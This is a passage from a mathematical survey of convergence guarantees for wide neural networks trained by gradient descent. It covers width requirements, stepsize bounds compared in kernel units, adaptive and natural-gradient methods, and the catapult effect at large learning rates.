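for a small constant c. Subtracting λ₀/4 for the random start and λ₀/4 for the movement leaves a least eigenvalue of at least λ₀/2. The bound counts every neuron that could switch anywhere within distance R. It therefore holds for all nearby weights at once, including the ones that training reaches, even though those depend on the random start.

Now let ε = u − y be the list of errors, as before. While the least eigenvalue of H(t) is at least λ₀/2,

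d‖ε‖²/dt = −2εᵀH(t)ε ≤ −λ₀‖ε‖²

and the squared error is at most e^(−λ₀t) times its starting value. The gradient for a single neuron is a sum of n terms, each the size of one error divided by √m, so the neuron moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) ‖ε(t)‖. This speed decays exponentially too. Integrating it over all time shows that no weight vector ever moves further than

R′ = 2√n ‖ε(0)‖ / (√m λ₀)

(The printed proof has half this value, because it integrates e^(−λ₀t) where the bound on the squared error gives only e^(−λ₀t/2). The slip does not affect the order of the result.)

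### Closing the circle

So far the reasoning is circular. The kernel stays close to its initial value because the weights do, the weights stay close because the error decays, and the error decays because the kernel stays close. Du and colleagues avoid this circularity with a proof by contradiction. They choose m large enough that R′ is smaller than R, and suppose that some weight vector eventually reaches distance R. Until the first time this happens, every weight vector is within R, so the least eigenvalue is at least λ₀/2, the error decays, and no weight vector can move further than R′. This contradicts the assumption that one reaches R, so all the bounds hold throughout training.

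The width in the theorem is whatever makes R′ smaller than R. Writing out both and squaring gives

m > constant × n⁵ ‖ε(0)‖² / (λ₀⁴δ²)

The starting outputs have variance 1/2 and the labels are bounded, so ‖ε(0)‖² is of order n on average. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound of order n/δ that holds with probability 1 − δ, and the requirement becomes

m of order n⁶ / (λ₀⁴δ³)

Four of the six powers of n come from the radius R. The fifth comes from allowing for the case where all n errors move a neuron in the same direction, and the sixth comes from the size of the initial error.

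To illustrate the theorem, Du and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 random inputs of length one in 1,000 dimensions. For such data, the kernel expansion from the previous section gives H∞ ≈ ¼XXᵀ + ¼I, where the rows of X are the inputs. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ run from about 0 to about 4, so those of H∞ run from about 0.25 to 1.25. With λ₀ = 0.25, the factor n⁶/λ₀⁴ in the theorem's width requirement is about 2.6 × 10²⁰, before allowing for constants or δ. The networks in the experiment were far narrower. As their width grew, training converged faster, fewer neurons switched and the largest movement of any weight vector shrank. These results support the mechanism but provide little evidence about the required width.

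In *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Song and Yang (2019) kept the same proof plan but reduced the n⁶ in the width requirement to n⁴, up to logarithmic factors. They replaced Markov's inequality with a sharper one for sums of independent variables, and measured the change in the kernel by the square root of the sum of its squared entries instead of the sum of their absolute values, which Du and colleagues used. These changes allow a radius R of order λ₀/n. The stepsize in their main theorem is still of order λ₀/n², so the small stepsize is a separate problem from the large width.

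### From a flow to a sequence of steps

The discrete theorem has the same width requirement as the one for gradient flow. With η of order λ₀/n² and probability at least 1 − δ,

‖εₖ‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ ‖ε₀‖² for every step k

where εₖ is the error after k steps. Du and colleagues call this a constant stepsize, and it is constant in the sense that it stays the same throughout training and does not depend on the width or the target error. It does depend on the data. Reaching a given accuracy takes a number of steps of order n²/λ₀², times the logarithm of the improvement.

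The contradiction argument no longer works as it stands, because a discrete path can jump from inside the radius R to outside it without ever being at distance R. The proof instead uses induction, assuming that the error bound holds at steps 0 to k. This bound limits every gradient computed so far, including the one for the next update, and so limits how far the weights can be from their start at step k + 1. The remaining task is to check that the error bound also holds at step k + 1.

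The integral over the neuron's speed becomes a sum of moves:

η √(n/m) ‖ε₀‖ × Σₖ (1 − ηλ₀/2)^(k/2) ≤ 4√n ‖ε₀‖ / (√m λ₀)

The bound on each move is proportional to η, and the geometric series adds up to at most 4/(ηλ₀), so η cancels from the bound on the total movement. That bound is only twice the one for gradient flow, so keeping the weights near their start does not by itself require a small stepsize.

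The sum relies on the error shrinking geometrically from the first step. *Global Convergence of Adaptive Gradient Methods for An Over-parameterized Neural Network* (Wu, Du and Ward, 2019) analyses a method that adjusts its own stepsize, for which this assumption can fail. If the stepsize starts too large, the loss may rise before it falls, so the proof needs a different induction to show that the rise is limited.

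### The error after one step

Let Δ be the change in the n predictions during step k + 1. The new error is εₖ + Δ, and its squared length is

‖εₖ₊₁‖² = ‖εₖ‖² + 2εₖ · Δ + ‖Δ‖²

The last term is the overshoot from taking a finite step, and it always adds to the error. It vanishes under gradient flow, where each step is infinitely short.

The middle term needs some care because of the kinks. For each input xᵢ, call a neuron safe if |wᵣ(0) · xᵢ| is at least R, and at risk otherwise. The weights before and after the step are both within R of their initial values, and so is the straight line between them. For a safe neuron, wᵣ · xᵢ therefore cannot change sign during the step, so the neuron's contribution to the prediction is exactly linear in the step. A neuron at risk may cross its kink partway, and then a linear estimate from the gradient at the beginning of the step gets its output wrong.

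If every neuron were safe, Δ would be −ηHₖεₖ, where Hₖ is the current kernel matrix. Du and colleagues therefore remove from Hₖ the part Pₖ that comes from neurons at risk, and add back q, the change those neurons really produce:

Δ = −η(Hₖ − Pₖ)εₖ + q

Substituting this into the middle term leaves four contributions to the change in squared error. In the table, C is a constant.

| Term | Origin | Upper bound, as a multiple of ‖εₖ‖² |
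|---|---|---|
| −2η εₖᵀHₖεₖ | linear decrease | −ηλ₀ |
| 2η εₖᵀPₖεₖ | removing the neurons at risk from the kernel | 2Cηn²R/δ |
| 2εₖ · q | what those neurons actually do | 2Cηn^(3/2)R/δ |
| ‖Δ‖² | overshoot | η²n² |

The second and third terms depend on how many neurons are at risk. Summed over all inputs, the count is at most a constant times mnR/δ, again by Markov's inequality. Both terms are proportional to η, and so is the linear decrease, which means that a smaller stepsize does nothing to make them relatively smaller. What helps is a smaller radius R, and hence a larger width. (In the discrete half of the paper, Du and colleagues print R = cλ₀/n², without the factor δ. The bounds in the table need that factor, and the width they state is the one that results from including it.)

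At every step, the proof counts all the neurons that could switch at any time during training, which overestimates the effect of switching. A neuron that actually switches during a given step must start that step close enough to its kink to cross it in one move. Both the number of such neurons and the error each one causes therefore tend to shrink with η, so small steps do reduce the actual disturbance. The proof doesn't use this fact because the width already keeps the overestimate small enough.

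### Where λ₀/n² comes from

That leaves the overshoot. Each neuron's gradient has length at most √(n/m) ‖εₖ‖, and the step moves its weights by η times that. A prediction adds up m neurons with a factor of 1/√m, so it changes by at most η√n ‖εₖ‖. Squaring this and summing over the n predictions gives

‖Δ‖² ≤ η²n² ‖εₖ‖²

The induction needs the squared error to shrink by a factor of at least 1 − ηλ₀/2, so the unwanted terms may use up half of the linear decrease. Song and Yang give explicit constants for this budget. They set R = λ₀/(64n), which with their sharper count keeps the two switching terms below ηλ₀/4 together. The overshoot gets another ηλ₀/4:

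η²n² ≤ ηλ₀/4, and so η ≤ λ₀/(4n²)

Nothing else in the proof requires a stepsize anywhere near this small.

The bound on the overshoot is crude because it assumes that every neuron is active on every input and that all the contributions add without cancelling. When the kernel is nearly fixed, Δ is close to −ηH∞εₖ, so ‖Δ‖² is at most about η²λ_max² ‖εₖ‖², and the bound in effect replaces λ_max by n. The true λ_max is at most n/2. It is close to n/2 when the inputs nearly coincide, but can be far smaller when they are spread out.

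For the 1,000 random inputs above, λ_max is about 1.25, so the stability limit is 2/1.25 = 1.6. The condition η ≤ λ₀/(4n²) allows stepsizes up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. At that stepsize, the theorem guarantees a tenfold reduction in squared error only after about 300 million steps.

Even with the correct λ_max, the proof would require a smaller stepsize than necessary because it bounds the decrease and the overshoot separately. These two worst cases can't occur for the same error, since the decrease is smallest when the error lies along the bottom eigenvector of the kernel and the overshoot is largest when it lies along the top one. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 4 and 0.5, separate bounds guarantee progress only if 16η² is less than 2η × 0.5, so η must be below 0.0625. The stability limit is 0.5, which is eight times higher.

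Wu, Du and Ward keep the two terms together, so they compare the overshoot in each direction only with the decrease in that direction. This raises the allowed stepsize to order 1/λ_max at the same width as Du and colleagues. The factor λ₀/n² therefore comes from the bounds, and training two-layer networks of that width does not require it. Later statements of the fixed-kernel result can differ considerably. For example, *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) has a constant stepsize of order one and a width of order 1/λ_min².

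### Deep networks

Du and colleagues only sketched how their argument might extend to more layers. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved convergence for deep ReLU networks by focusing on the loss as a function of the weights rather than on the predictions. Here the network has D hidden layers of m neurons each and a single output, and ρ is the smallest distance between any two training inputs. The loss is again a sum of squared errors, and gradient descent trains the hidden layers while the input and output layers keep their random weights.

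Signal growth is harder to bound in deep networks than in two-layer ones. A simple bound lets each layer double the size of a signal, so D layers could magnify it by 2^D. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that near the random start a product of consecutive layers magnifies signals by at most order √D, even after small changes to the weights. All their bounds are therefore polynomial in the depth.

In place of a kernel eigenvalue, they bound the size of the gradient. For all weights W sufficiently close to the start, and up to constant factors,

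(ρm/n²) L(W) ≤ ‖∇L(W)‖² ≤ Dmn L(W)

The left-hand inequality means that the gradient is nonzero wherever the loss is positive, so this region contains no bad local minima or saddle points. The inequality plays the same role as λ₀, because for squared loss ‖∇L‖² equals εᵀHε, so a lower bound on the gradient for every possible error gives a lower bound on the kernel's least eigenvalue.

The proof of the lower bound must show that the gradients from different examples do not cancel. Allen-Zhu and colleagues take the example with the largest error and look at the last hidden layer. A fraction of order ρ/n of its neurons are close to their activation threshold on that example but not on any other. They then split the layer's random weights into a large part and a small independent part. The small part determines whether these neurons are on for the chosen example, but does not change their state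 on the others. The other examples' gradients are therefore fixed before the chosen example's gradient is known, so they cannot reliably cancel it.

A large gradient does not guarantee that a finite step lowers the loss. The descent lemma would do so for a smooth function, but a ReLU network's gradient jumps. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove a substitute that they call semi-smoothness. If W is within a small distance ω of the starting weights, then for any small change V,

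L(W + V) ≤ L(W) + ∇L(W) · V + A √L(W) ‖V‖ + B ‖V‖²

where A is of order ω^(1/3) D² √(nm log m) and B is of order nD²m. The term with B corresponds to the curvature term in the descent lemma. The term with A is new, and it is there because of the kinks. A single ReLU shows why it grows in proportion to ‖V‖ and not to its square. Just to the left of zero its slope is 0, so the gradient predicts that a step to the right will change nothing, but the output in fact rises by almost the full length of the step. In a wide network such errors come only from neurons that switch, and within distance ω these number at most about mω^(2/3)D per layer. That is why A becomes small along with ω.

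For a gradient step, V is −η∇L, and the inequality turns into

L(Wₜ₊₁) ≤ L(Wₜ) − η‖∇L‖² + ηA √L(Wₜ) ‖∇L‖ + η²B ‖∇L‖²

Allen-Zhu and colleagues put the lower bound on the gradient into the decrease and the upper bound into the two terms that follow. As multiples of the current loss, and up to constants, the three terms become:

- ηρm/n² for the decrease
- ηnD²m ω^(1/3) √(log m) for the kinks
- η²n²D²m² for the curvature

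As in the two-layer proof, the kink term is proportional to η, so only a larger width can make it small enough. The weights travel a distance ω of order n³ log m/(ρ√m), and putting this into the second line gives the required width, of order n²⁴D¹² log⁵m/ρ⁸. The curvature term limits the stepsize:

η²n²D²m² ≤ constant × ηρm/n², and so η is at most of order ρ/(n⁴D²m)

This is the two-layer condition with ρm/n² in place of λ₀ and nDm in place of n. Both conditions come from comparing the least possible progress with the greatest possible overshoot.

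The factor 1/m appears only because the network, like the standard form described earlier, has no explicit 1/√m in front of its output. The other factors can be partly removed. The curvature term is a multiple of ‖∇L‖², so one can compare it directly with the decrease η‖∇L‖², and then η only has to be below order 1/B, or 1/(nD²m). This removes the separation ρ and three powers of n from the stepsize. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, obtained a stepsize of order 1/(D²m) for a single output, under their own scaling of the loss.

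For stochastic gradient descent with batches of b examples, Allen-Zhu and colleagues use an even smaller stepsize, of order bρ/(n⁵D²m log²m). A single batch can raise the total loss even when batches lower it on average, so they also have to bound how much a run of unlucky batches could raise the loss.

They did not try to tighten any of these powers and attribute most of them to the kinks in ReLU. A smooth activation would remove the term with A and greatly reduce the required width. The curvature term would remain, so the stepsize would still need a limit.

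Allen-Zhu and colleagues also looked at ordinary training, where the weights often leave the region that the theorems cover. They trained VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with momentum and a learning rate that started at 0.1, and plotted the loss around the current weights at six points between epochs 5 and 160. At each point the gradient was still sizeable, and moving against it lowered the loss. Each plot covers only two directions, so it can't confirm inequalities that must hold in every direction. But the loss landscape evidently stayed favourable well beyond the tiny neighbourhood in the proof, and training made progress there with steps far larger than the theorem allows.

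## How small the stepsizes are, and which limits are real

Some stepsizes in the convergence theorems are near 1, while others shrink with the fourth power of the number of examples and also with the width. Much of this difference comes from the choice of units. The rest comes from loose bounds and, in some cases, from the stability limit itself.

### Five theorems side by side

Four of the five theorems in the table below have already appeared. The fifth, from *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019), concerns deep classifiers trained with logistic loss. The table omits constants, logarithms and failure probabilities, and assumes a single output. As before, D is the depth and ρ is the smallest distance between two inputs.

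| Theorem | Network | Loss | Required width | Stepsize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | two-layer ReLU, output factor 1/√m | squared, summed | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | λ₀/n² |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | deep ReLU, no output factor | squared, summed | n²⁴D¹²/ρ⁸ | ρ/(n⁴D²m) |
| Zou and Gu | deep ReLU, no output factor | squared, averaged | n⁸D¹²/ρ⁴ | 1/(D²m) |
| Lee and colleagues | any fixed depth, smooth activation, NTK parameterisation | squared, summed | large enough (no formula) | 2/(λ_min + λ_max) |
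| Chen and colleagues | deep ReLU, output factor √m | logistic, averaged | polynomial in D and R, logarithmic in n | 1/(Dm) |

In the last row, R measures how far the linearised network's weights have to move to fit the labels.

Multiplying each stepsize by λ_max puts them all on a common scale, called kernel units, where the stability limit for squared loss is always 2. We also divide by n if the loss is averaged, and by 4 if it is logistic, because the second derivative of logistic loss with respect to the output is at most 1/4.

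For the deep ReLU networks, λ_max is at most of order Dmn, because the previous section's upper bound on ‖∇L‖² is of order DmnL. Zou and Gu use the same network. Chen and colleagues multiply the output by √m but draw the output weights with variance 1/m, which gives the same function at the start. They also train the output layer, which adds about as much to the kernel as one more hidden layer would.

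| Theorem | λ_max, at most of order | Stepsize in kernel units |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | n | at most of order λ₀/n |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Dmn | at most of order ρ/(n³D) |
| Zou and Gu | Dmn | at most of order 1/D |
| Lee and colleagues | (enters the stepsize directly) | up to a value between 1 and 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Dmn | at most of order 1 |

The width no longer appears in any row, and only the first two stepsizes still have to shrink as the dataset grows. The "at most" is there because λ_max can be smaller than its bound. In the deep networks, though, λ_max is proportional to n at any fixed depth, because ReLU outputs are never negative, which makes the hidden-layer signals for different inputs point in broadly the same direction.

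### When 1/m is a constant in disguise

A stepsize of 1/m sounds hopeless for a wide network. But take the two-layer network with its factor of 1/√m, and write each weight vector as wᵣ = √m vᵣ. Since ReLU satisfies σ(√m z) = √m σ(z), the two factors cancel:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ · x) = Σᵣ aᵣ σ(vᵣ · x)

The function is the same, but its gradient with respect to vᵣ is √m times its gradient with respect to wᵣ. A gradient step on vᵣ with stepsize η′ therefore changes wᵣ = √m vᵣ by

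−√m η′ × √m ∂L/∂wᵣ = −(mη′) ∂L/∂wᵣ

Training the v version with stepsize 1/m is the same, step for step, as training the w version with stepsize 1. The v version's kernel is m times larger, so ηλ_max is the same for both. By the same conversion, the stepsize of order 1/(Dm) in Chen and colleagues' theorem corresponds to one of order 1/D in the w version, which is constant at a fixed depth.

People working on these proofs knew about the problem early on. In 2018, Allen-Zhu and colleagues called a comparison of learning rates unfair because Du and colleagues, who appeared to use a rate m times larger than an earlier paper did, had also rescaled the network by √m.

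The confusion persisted in *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Noy, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which compares stepsizes after replacing m with the width that each theorem requires. Zou and Gu's stepsize of 1/(D²m) then becomes 1/(n⁸D¹⁴), compared with λ₀/n² for Du and colleagues, whose network already has the factor 1/√m. With 1,000 examples and one hidden layer, Zou and Gu's stepsize is 10⁻²⁴ and Du and colleagues' is λ₀ × 10⁻⁶. In kernel units the order reverses, because Zou and Gu's stepsize is a constant for one hidden layer and Du and colleagues' is at most about λ₀/1,000.

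Noy and colleagues prove their theorem for a modified network, in which a separate set of fixed random weights determines which neurons are on. For fixed input and output dimensions, the stepsize is of order 1/(n⁴D³) and the width m is of order n²D, so the stepsize is of order 1/(Dm²). In their scaling, the diagonal entries of the kernel grow like Dm², so the stepsize is again small mostly because the network is wide.

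### Loose bounds and the real limit

Units explain none of the smallness in the theorem by Du and colleagues, because its network is already in the NTK parameterisation. The limiting kernel matrix has trace n/2, so λ_max is at most n/2, and the stability limit satisfies

2/λ_max ≥ 4/n

For any dataset of n unit-length inputs, λ₀ is at most 1/2, so the stability limit is at least 32n times the allowed stepsize of λ₀/(4n²). With 1,000 examples, the limit is at least 32,000 times the allowed stepsize.

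The real factor is usually worse. The next table compares the earlier dataset of 1,000 random inputs, which are nearly perpendicular, with 1,000 inputs all 60 degrees apart. In the second dataset, every off-diagonal kernel entry is 1/6, so λ_max is 1/2 + 999/6 = 167 and λ₀ is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. The last two rows show the number of steps needed to cut the squared error tenfold, first under the theorem's guarantee at the theorem's stepsize, then in the worst case of the fixed-kernel model at η = 1/λ_max.

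| | Nearly perpendicular | All 60 degrees apart |
|---|---|---|
| λ₀ | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| λ_max | 1.25 | 167 |
| Stability limit, 2/λ_max | 1.6 | 0.012 |
| Allowed stepsize, λ₀/(4n²) | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Steps guaranteed by the theorem | 300 million | 170 million |
| Steps at η = 1/λ_max | 6 | 577 |

The stepsize the theorem allows hardly differs between the two datasets, although their stability limits differ by a factor of more than 100. The allowed stepsize is even slightly larger for the dataset with the smaller stability limit.

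The drop in the stability limit from 1.6 to 0.012 is a property of the fixed-kernel model, so no better proof can remove it. When inputs resemble one another, a step that corrects one prediction also moves all the others, and with a summed loss these effects add up. But the limit's apparent dependence on n also comes partly from summing the loss instead of averaging it. For the averaged loss, the limit is 2n/λ_max, which is at least 4 for this network regardless of the number of examples. It is 1,600 for the first dataset and about 12 for the second.

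One can also estimate the stability limit for summed loss without computing the kernel. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and let ‖X‖² be the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. The kernel's expansion in powers of x · x′ starts with (x · x′)/4 and has no negative coefficients, so λ_max is at least ‖X‖²/4. Schur's inequality for entrywise products of matrices gives λ_max ≤ ‖X‖²/2. The limit therefore lies between 4/‖X‖² and 8/‖X‖². For the inputs 60 degrees apart, ‖X‖² is 500.5, so the bounds are 0.008 and 0.016, and the true limit is 0.012.

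### Tightening the proof for deep networks

Zou and Gu analyse the same network as Allen-Zhu and colleagues, but the two stepsizes differ by a factor of order n³/ρ in kernel units. That factor came from loose analysis, and the previous section showed how to remove it. The remaining factor of 1/D in Zou and Gu's stepsize probably comes from loose analysis too, because the curvature bound depends only on how far the furthest-moving layer moves, and so must hold even if every layer moves that far.

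Zou and Gu also tightened two other estimates, the first of which is the lower bound on the gradient. They counted the neurons near their threshold for all n examples, while Allen-Zhu and colleagues counted them for a single example. The groups for different examples don't overlap, so the lower bound improves by a factor of n.

Their other improvement concerns how far the weights travel. Suppose each step lowers the loss by at least cη‖∇L‖² for some constant c, and ‖∇L‖² is at least μL. Then

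√Lₜ − √Lₜ₊₁ ≥ (Lₜ − Lₜ₊₁)/(2√Lₜ) ≥ cη‖∇L‖²/(2√Lₜ) ≥ (c√μ/2) η‖∇L‖

The last quantity is proportional to the step length η‖∇L‖. Summed over all steps, the left-hand side telescopes to at most √L₀, so the whole path has length at most 2√L₀/(c√μ), whatever the stepsize. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead bounded each step using the largest gradient possible at the current loss, which gives a larger bound on the path length and therefore requires a larger width. With both changes, the required width falls from order n²⁴/ρ⁸ to n⁸/ρ⁴, and the number of steps from n⁶D²/ρ² to n²D²/ρ.

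Zou and Gu's stepsize for stochastic gradient descent is much smaller, of order ρ/(n³m log m) with one example per step, and converting to kernel units does not remove the n³. Most of that factor also looks like slack in the proof. A step on one example multiplies that example's error by about 1 − ηK(x, x), and K(x, x) is only of order Dm here. If a fixed-kernel model can fit all the labels exactly, single-example steps of order 1/(Dm) never move the weights further from a solution. This is harder to prove for a real network, because the proof must also allow for runs of unlucky examples.

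### Stepsizes set by the kernel's norm

For two-layer networks and squared loss, Wu, Du and Ward closed most of the gap in 2019 with the stepsize of order 1/λ_max mentioned earlier. The key step is short. In the fixed-kernel model, the squared error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ)² at each step. If ηλ is at most 1, then

(1 − ηλ)² ≤ 1 − ηλ ≤ 1 − ηλ₀

so any η up to 1/λ_max guarantees a decrease in every direction at once. A somewhat smaller constant leaves room for the real network's departure from the model.

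The number of steps is then of order λ_max/λ₀, times a logarithm, instead of n²/λ₀². In their experiments, λ_max stayed bounded when the inputs were roughly perpendicular, so the step count doesn't have to grow with the dataset. Zou and Gu also list a result by Samet Oymak and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi with a step count of order ‖X‖²/λ₀. By the estimate above, ‖X‖² is within a factor of four of λ_max, so the two rates agree up to constants.

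A practitioner usually doesn't know λ_max, and Wu, Du and Ward propose a method, AdaLoss, that does not need it. The method divides a base stepsize η by a number bₖ that grows with the error:

bₖ₊₁² = bₖ² + α²√n ‖εₖ‖

where α controls how quickly it grows. If η/b₀ is small enough at the start, AdaLoss behaves much like ordinary gradient descent, with some extra steps that depend on α. Suppose instead that η/b₀ is too large. As long as the squared error stays above a target τ, each step adds at least α²√(nτ) to bₖ². After at most

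((ηCλ_max)² − b₀²) / (α²√(nτ))

steps, where C is a constant, either the error has reached the target or the effective stepsize η/bₖ has fallen to 1/(Cλ_max), where gradient descent converges.

The theorem holds for all positive η, b₀ and α, but the required width depends on their values. It is the width from Du and colleagues plus a term proportional to (η/α)⁴, because a large initial stepsize can move the weights further before the stepsize comes down. AdaLoss automatically finds a stepsize below the stability limit, but it does not raise that limit. A bad initial guess adds a number of steps that grows like 1/√τ.

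### Natural gradient

Even at the best stepsize, gradient descent is slow when λ_max/λ₀ is large. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, analyse a method that avoids this conflict between steep and flat directions. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by an inverse curvature matrix. For squared loss with more weights than examples, the update is

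θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ εₖ

where J holds the output gradients, as before. To first order, the predictions change by J times the weight update. The product JJᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ is the identity, so

εₖ₊₁ ≈ (1 − η) εₖ

Because the kernel cancels, every part of the error shrinks at the same rate, and in the infinite-width limit a stepsize of 1 fits the training data in a single step.

At finite width J changes along the way. Zhang and colleagues assume that within a certain distance of the start it changes by at most (C/3)√λ_min, for some C below 1/2, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix. They then prove convergence for

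η ≤ (1 − 2C)/(1 + C)²

This bound is 0.66 when C is 0.1 and approaches 1 as C goes to zero. For the two-layer ReLU network with standard Gaussian weights, they show that a width of order n⁴/(λ₀⁴δ³) is enough to satisfy the assumption with probability 1 − δ. They also plot single updates at stepsizes from 0 to 1 for networks with two hidden layers trained on two classes of MNIST digits. With 6,000 neurons per layer, the changes in the predictions matched the formula almost exactly.

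The natural gradient's advantage over ordinary gradient descent is that its number of steps does not depend on λ_max/λ₀, a ratio that is 501 for the 1,000 inputs 60 degrees apart. Zhang and colleagues describe the advantage as an increase in the maximum stepsize from order 1/n to order 1, but that comparison mixes units, because only the natural gradient's stepsize is a pure number. In kernel units, both methods allow stepsizes of order one.

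Each exact step requires a lot of computation, though, because it involves inverting an n × n matrix or solving an equivalent system. Zhang and colleagues also analyze K-FAC, an approximation that reduces the computation by replacing the curvature matrix with a product of two smaller ones. Their guarantee for K-FAC has a stepsize of order λ_min(XᵀX), and the convergence rate depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of XᵀX. Part of the conflict therefore returns, but it now comes from the inputs instead of the kernel.

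### A faster rate at the same stepsize

The ratio λ_max/λ₀ describes the worst case, in which the error lies along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu argue that real labels are far from this case. They measured the initial errors of convolutional and fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and found that, apart from the top few eigenvectors, the squared error along an eigenvector is roughly proportional to its eigenvalue. For the labels alone, the squared component along an eigenvector is roughly proportional to the eigenvalue squared.

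For example, when two inputs are close together, the small eigenvalue belongs to the eigenvector (1, −1)/√2, which corresponds to the two predictions being wrong in opposite directions. The labels' squared component along this eigenvector is (y₁ − y₂)²/2. If similar inputs have similar labels, this component is also tiny when the inputs are close enough to make the eigenvalue tiny.

If the initial squared error along each eigenvector is about c times its eigenvalue, the fixed-kernel solution gives

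L(t) ≈ (c/2) Σᵢ λᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ

Suppose there are 1,000 eigenvalues, 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on down to 10⁻⁶, and η is 0.5, a quarter of the stability limit. After 1,000 steps, the worst-case bound guarantees only a 0.1% fall in the loss, while the sum predicts a fall of about 98.4%. Marreddy and Liu likewise found that, for a five-layer convolutional network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the classical bound was nearly flat while their formula tracked the training curve.

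The stepsize itself has not grown. The order-one stepsize mentioned in the previous section comes from an older theorem that they restate as background. Their own theorem requires

η ≤ 1 / (2β + β_f √(2L(θ₀)))

where β bounds the curvature of the loss and β_f that of the network's output. This is constant over time, but β is at least about λ_max for a wide network, so the stepsize is at most about a quarter of the stability limit. The theorem also excludes ReLU, and the width it requires grows at least as fast as 1/λ_min¹⁰ with a single hidden layer. It assumes, too, that the proportionality holds along every eigenvector, including the top few where the measurements did not show it. The result is good evidence that training at an ordinary stable stepsize is much faster than the worst case, and it says little about larger steps.

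### Are there only two exceptions?

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues state that NTK analyses assume vanishing stepsizes, with "only two exceptions", the classification results of Ji and Telgarsky and of Chen and colleagues. Their examples of analyses that assume vanishing stepsizes include those of Du and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, and Zou and Gu.

The first two examples are valid, since those stepsizes shrink as the dataset grows, even in kernel units. Zou and Gu's is not. Their stepsize, as stated, falls like 1/m, but so does that of Chen and colleagues. For networks with the same output scale, the two differ only by a factor of the depth, so at fixed depth, if one counts as constant, the other does too.

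The count also leaves out Lee and colleagues, whose threshold, 2/(λ_min + λ_max), does not shrink with width in the NTK parameterisation or depend on the target error. It can shrink with n under the summed loss they analyse, but for an averaged loss it has a positive lower bound independent of n. Their theorem gives no explicit width, which could be a reason to exclude it. Wu, Du and Ward do give an explicit width, and their stepsize, converted to an averaged loss, is of order n/λ_max and so never vanishes.

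The claim is easier to defend for logistic loss, which is the loss studied in the paper that makes it. Both named exceptions use logistic loss, while Lee and colleagues' threshold and Wu, Du and Ward's theorem are for squared loss. The squared-loss proofs also rely on the error decaying geometrically, which it does not do under logistic loss.

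## Squared loss with stepsizes above the stability limit

With a fixed kernel and squared loss, any stepsize above 2/λ_max makes the error grow without bound, but real networks can recover. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) trained wide networks at stepsizes up to about six times this limit. The loss rose sharply for a few steps while the kernel shrank, and then training converged. They called this the catapult effect and found a small network where it can be derived exactly.

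In this section λ₀ is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel at the start of training, as in most papers on catapults, and not the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel, as it was in the convergence proofs above. Lewkowycz and colleagues average the loss over the examples and divide the kernel by n, so the stability limit in their units is 2/λ₀.

### Two exact equations

The network has m hidden neurons, no activation function and a single training example, the input 1 with label 0. With u for the input weights and v for the output weights, the output is

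f = (1/√m) u · v

and the loss is f²/2. Gradient descent trains both layers. If the output weights were fixed, the model would be linear in its weights and its kernel could never change.

The gradient of f is v/√m with respect to u, and u/√m with respect to v. The kernel is a single number, the squared length of the whole gradient:

λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m

One step of gradient descent gives

u′ = u − (ηf/√m) v and v′ = v − (ηf/√m) u

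Multiplying out u′ · v′ gives the new output, and adding the squared lengths of u′ and v′ gives the new kernel:

f′ = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/m) f

λ′ = λ − (ηf²/m)(4 − ηλ)

Both equations are exact, and neither contains the individual weights. The first is the fixed-kernel rule with an extra term, η²f²/m. The 4 in the second comes from the cross terms in ‖u′‖² and ‖v′‖². Each is −2(ηf/√m) u · v, which equals −2ηf² because u · v = √m f.

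### Three ranges of stepsize

At the start of training, the output f is of order one, so every term with a factor of 1/m is negligible in a wide network. The kernel therefore barely changes, and each step multiplies f by about 1 − ηλ₀.

If η is below 2/λ₀, the output shrinks geometrically from the first step. The total change in the kernel is of order 1/m, and the fixed-kernel theory applies.

If η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the output grows and changes sign at every step. The kernel falls, because 4 − ηλ is positive, but at first it falls imperceptibly. Once |f| is of order √m, f²/m is of order one and the kernel drops by a substantial amount in a single step. The output cannot keep growing, because λ is a sum of squares and can never be negative. All the drops together therefore come to at most λ₀:

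(η/m) Σₜ fₜ² (4 − ηλₜ) ≤ λ₀

Since the kernel only falls, each bracket is at least 4 − ηλ₀, and so

Σₜ fₜ² ≤ mλ₀ / (η(4 − ηλ₀))

Because the infinite sum of squares is finite, its terms go to zero, and so does the loss. The kernel must also end at or below 2/η, unless a step lands exactly on f = 0, because otherwise a small output would start growing again. For this model, the kernel at zero loss equals the sharpness, so training ends at a flatter minimum than the ones near its starting point.

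If η is above 4/λ₀, the bracket 4 − ηλ is negative, so the kernel grows along with the output. The larger kernel makes the output grow faster, and training diverges.

### An example by hand

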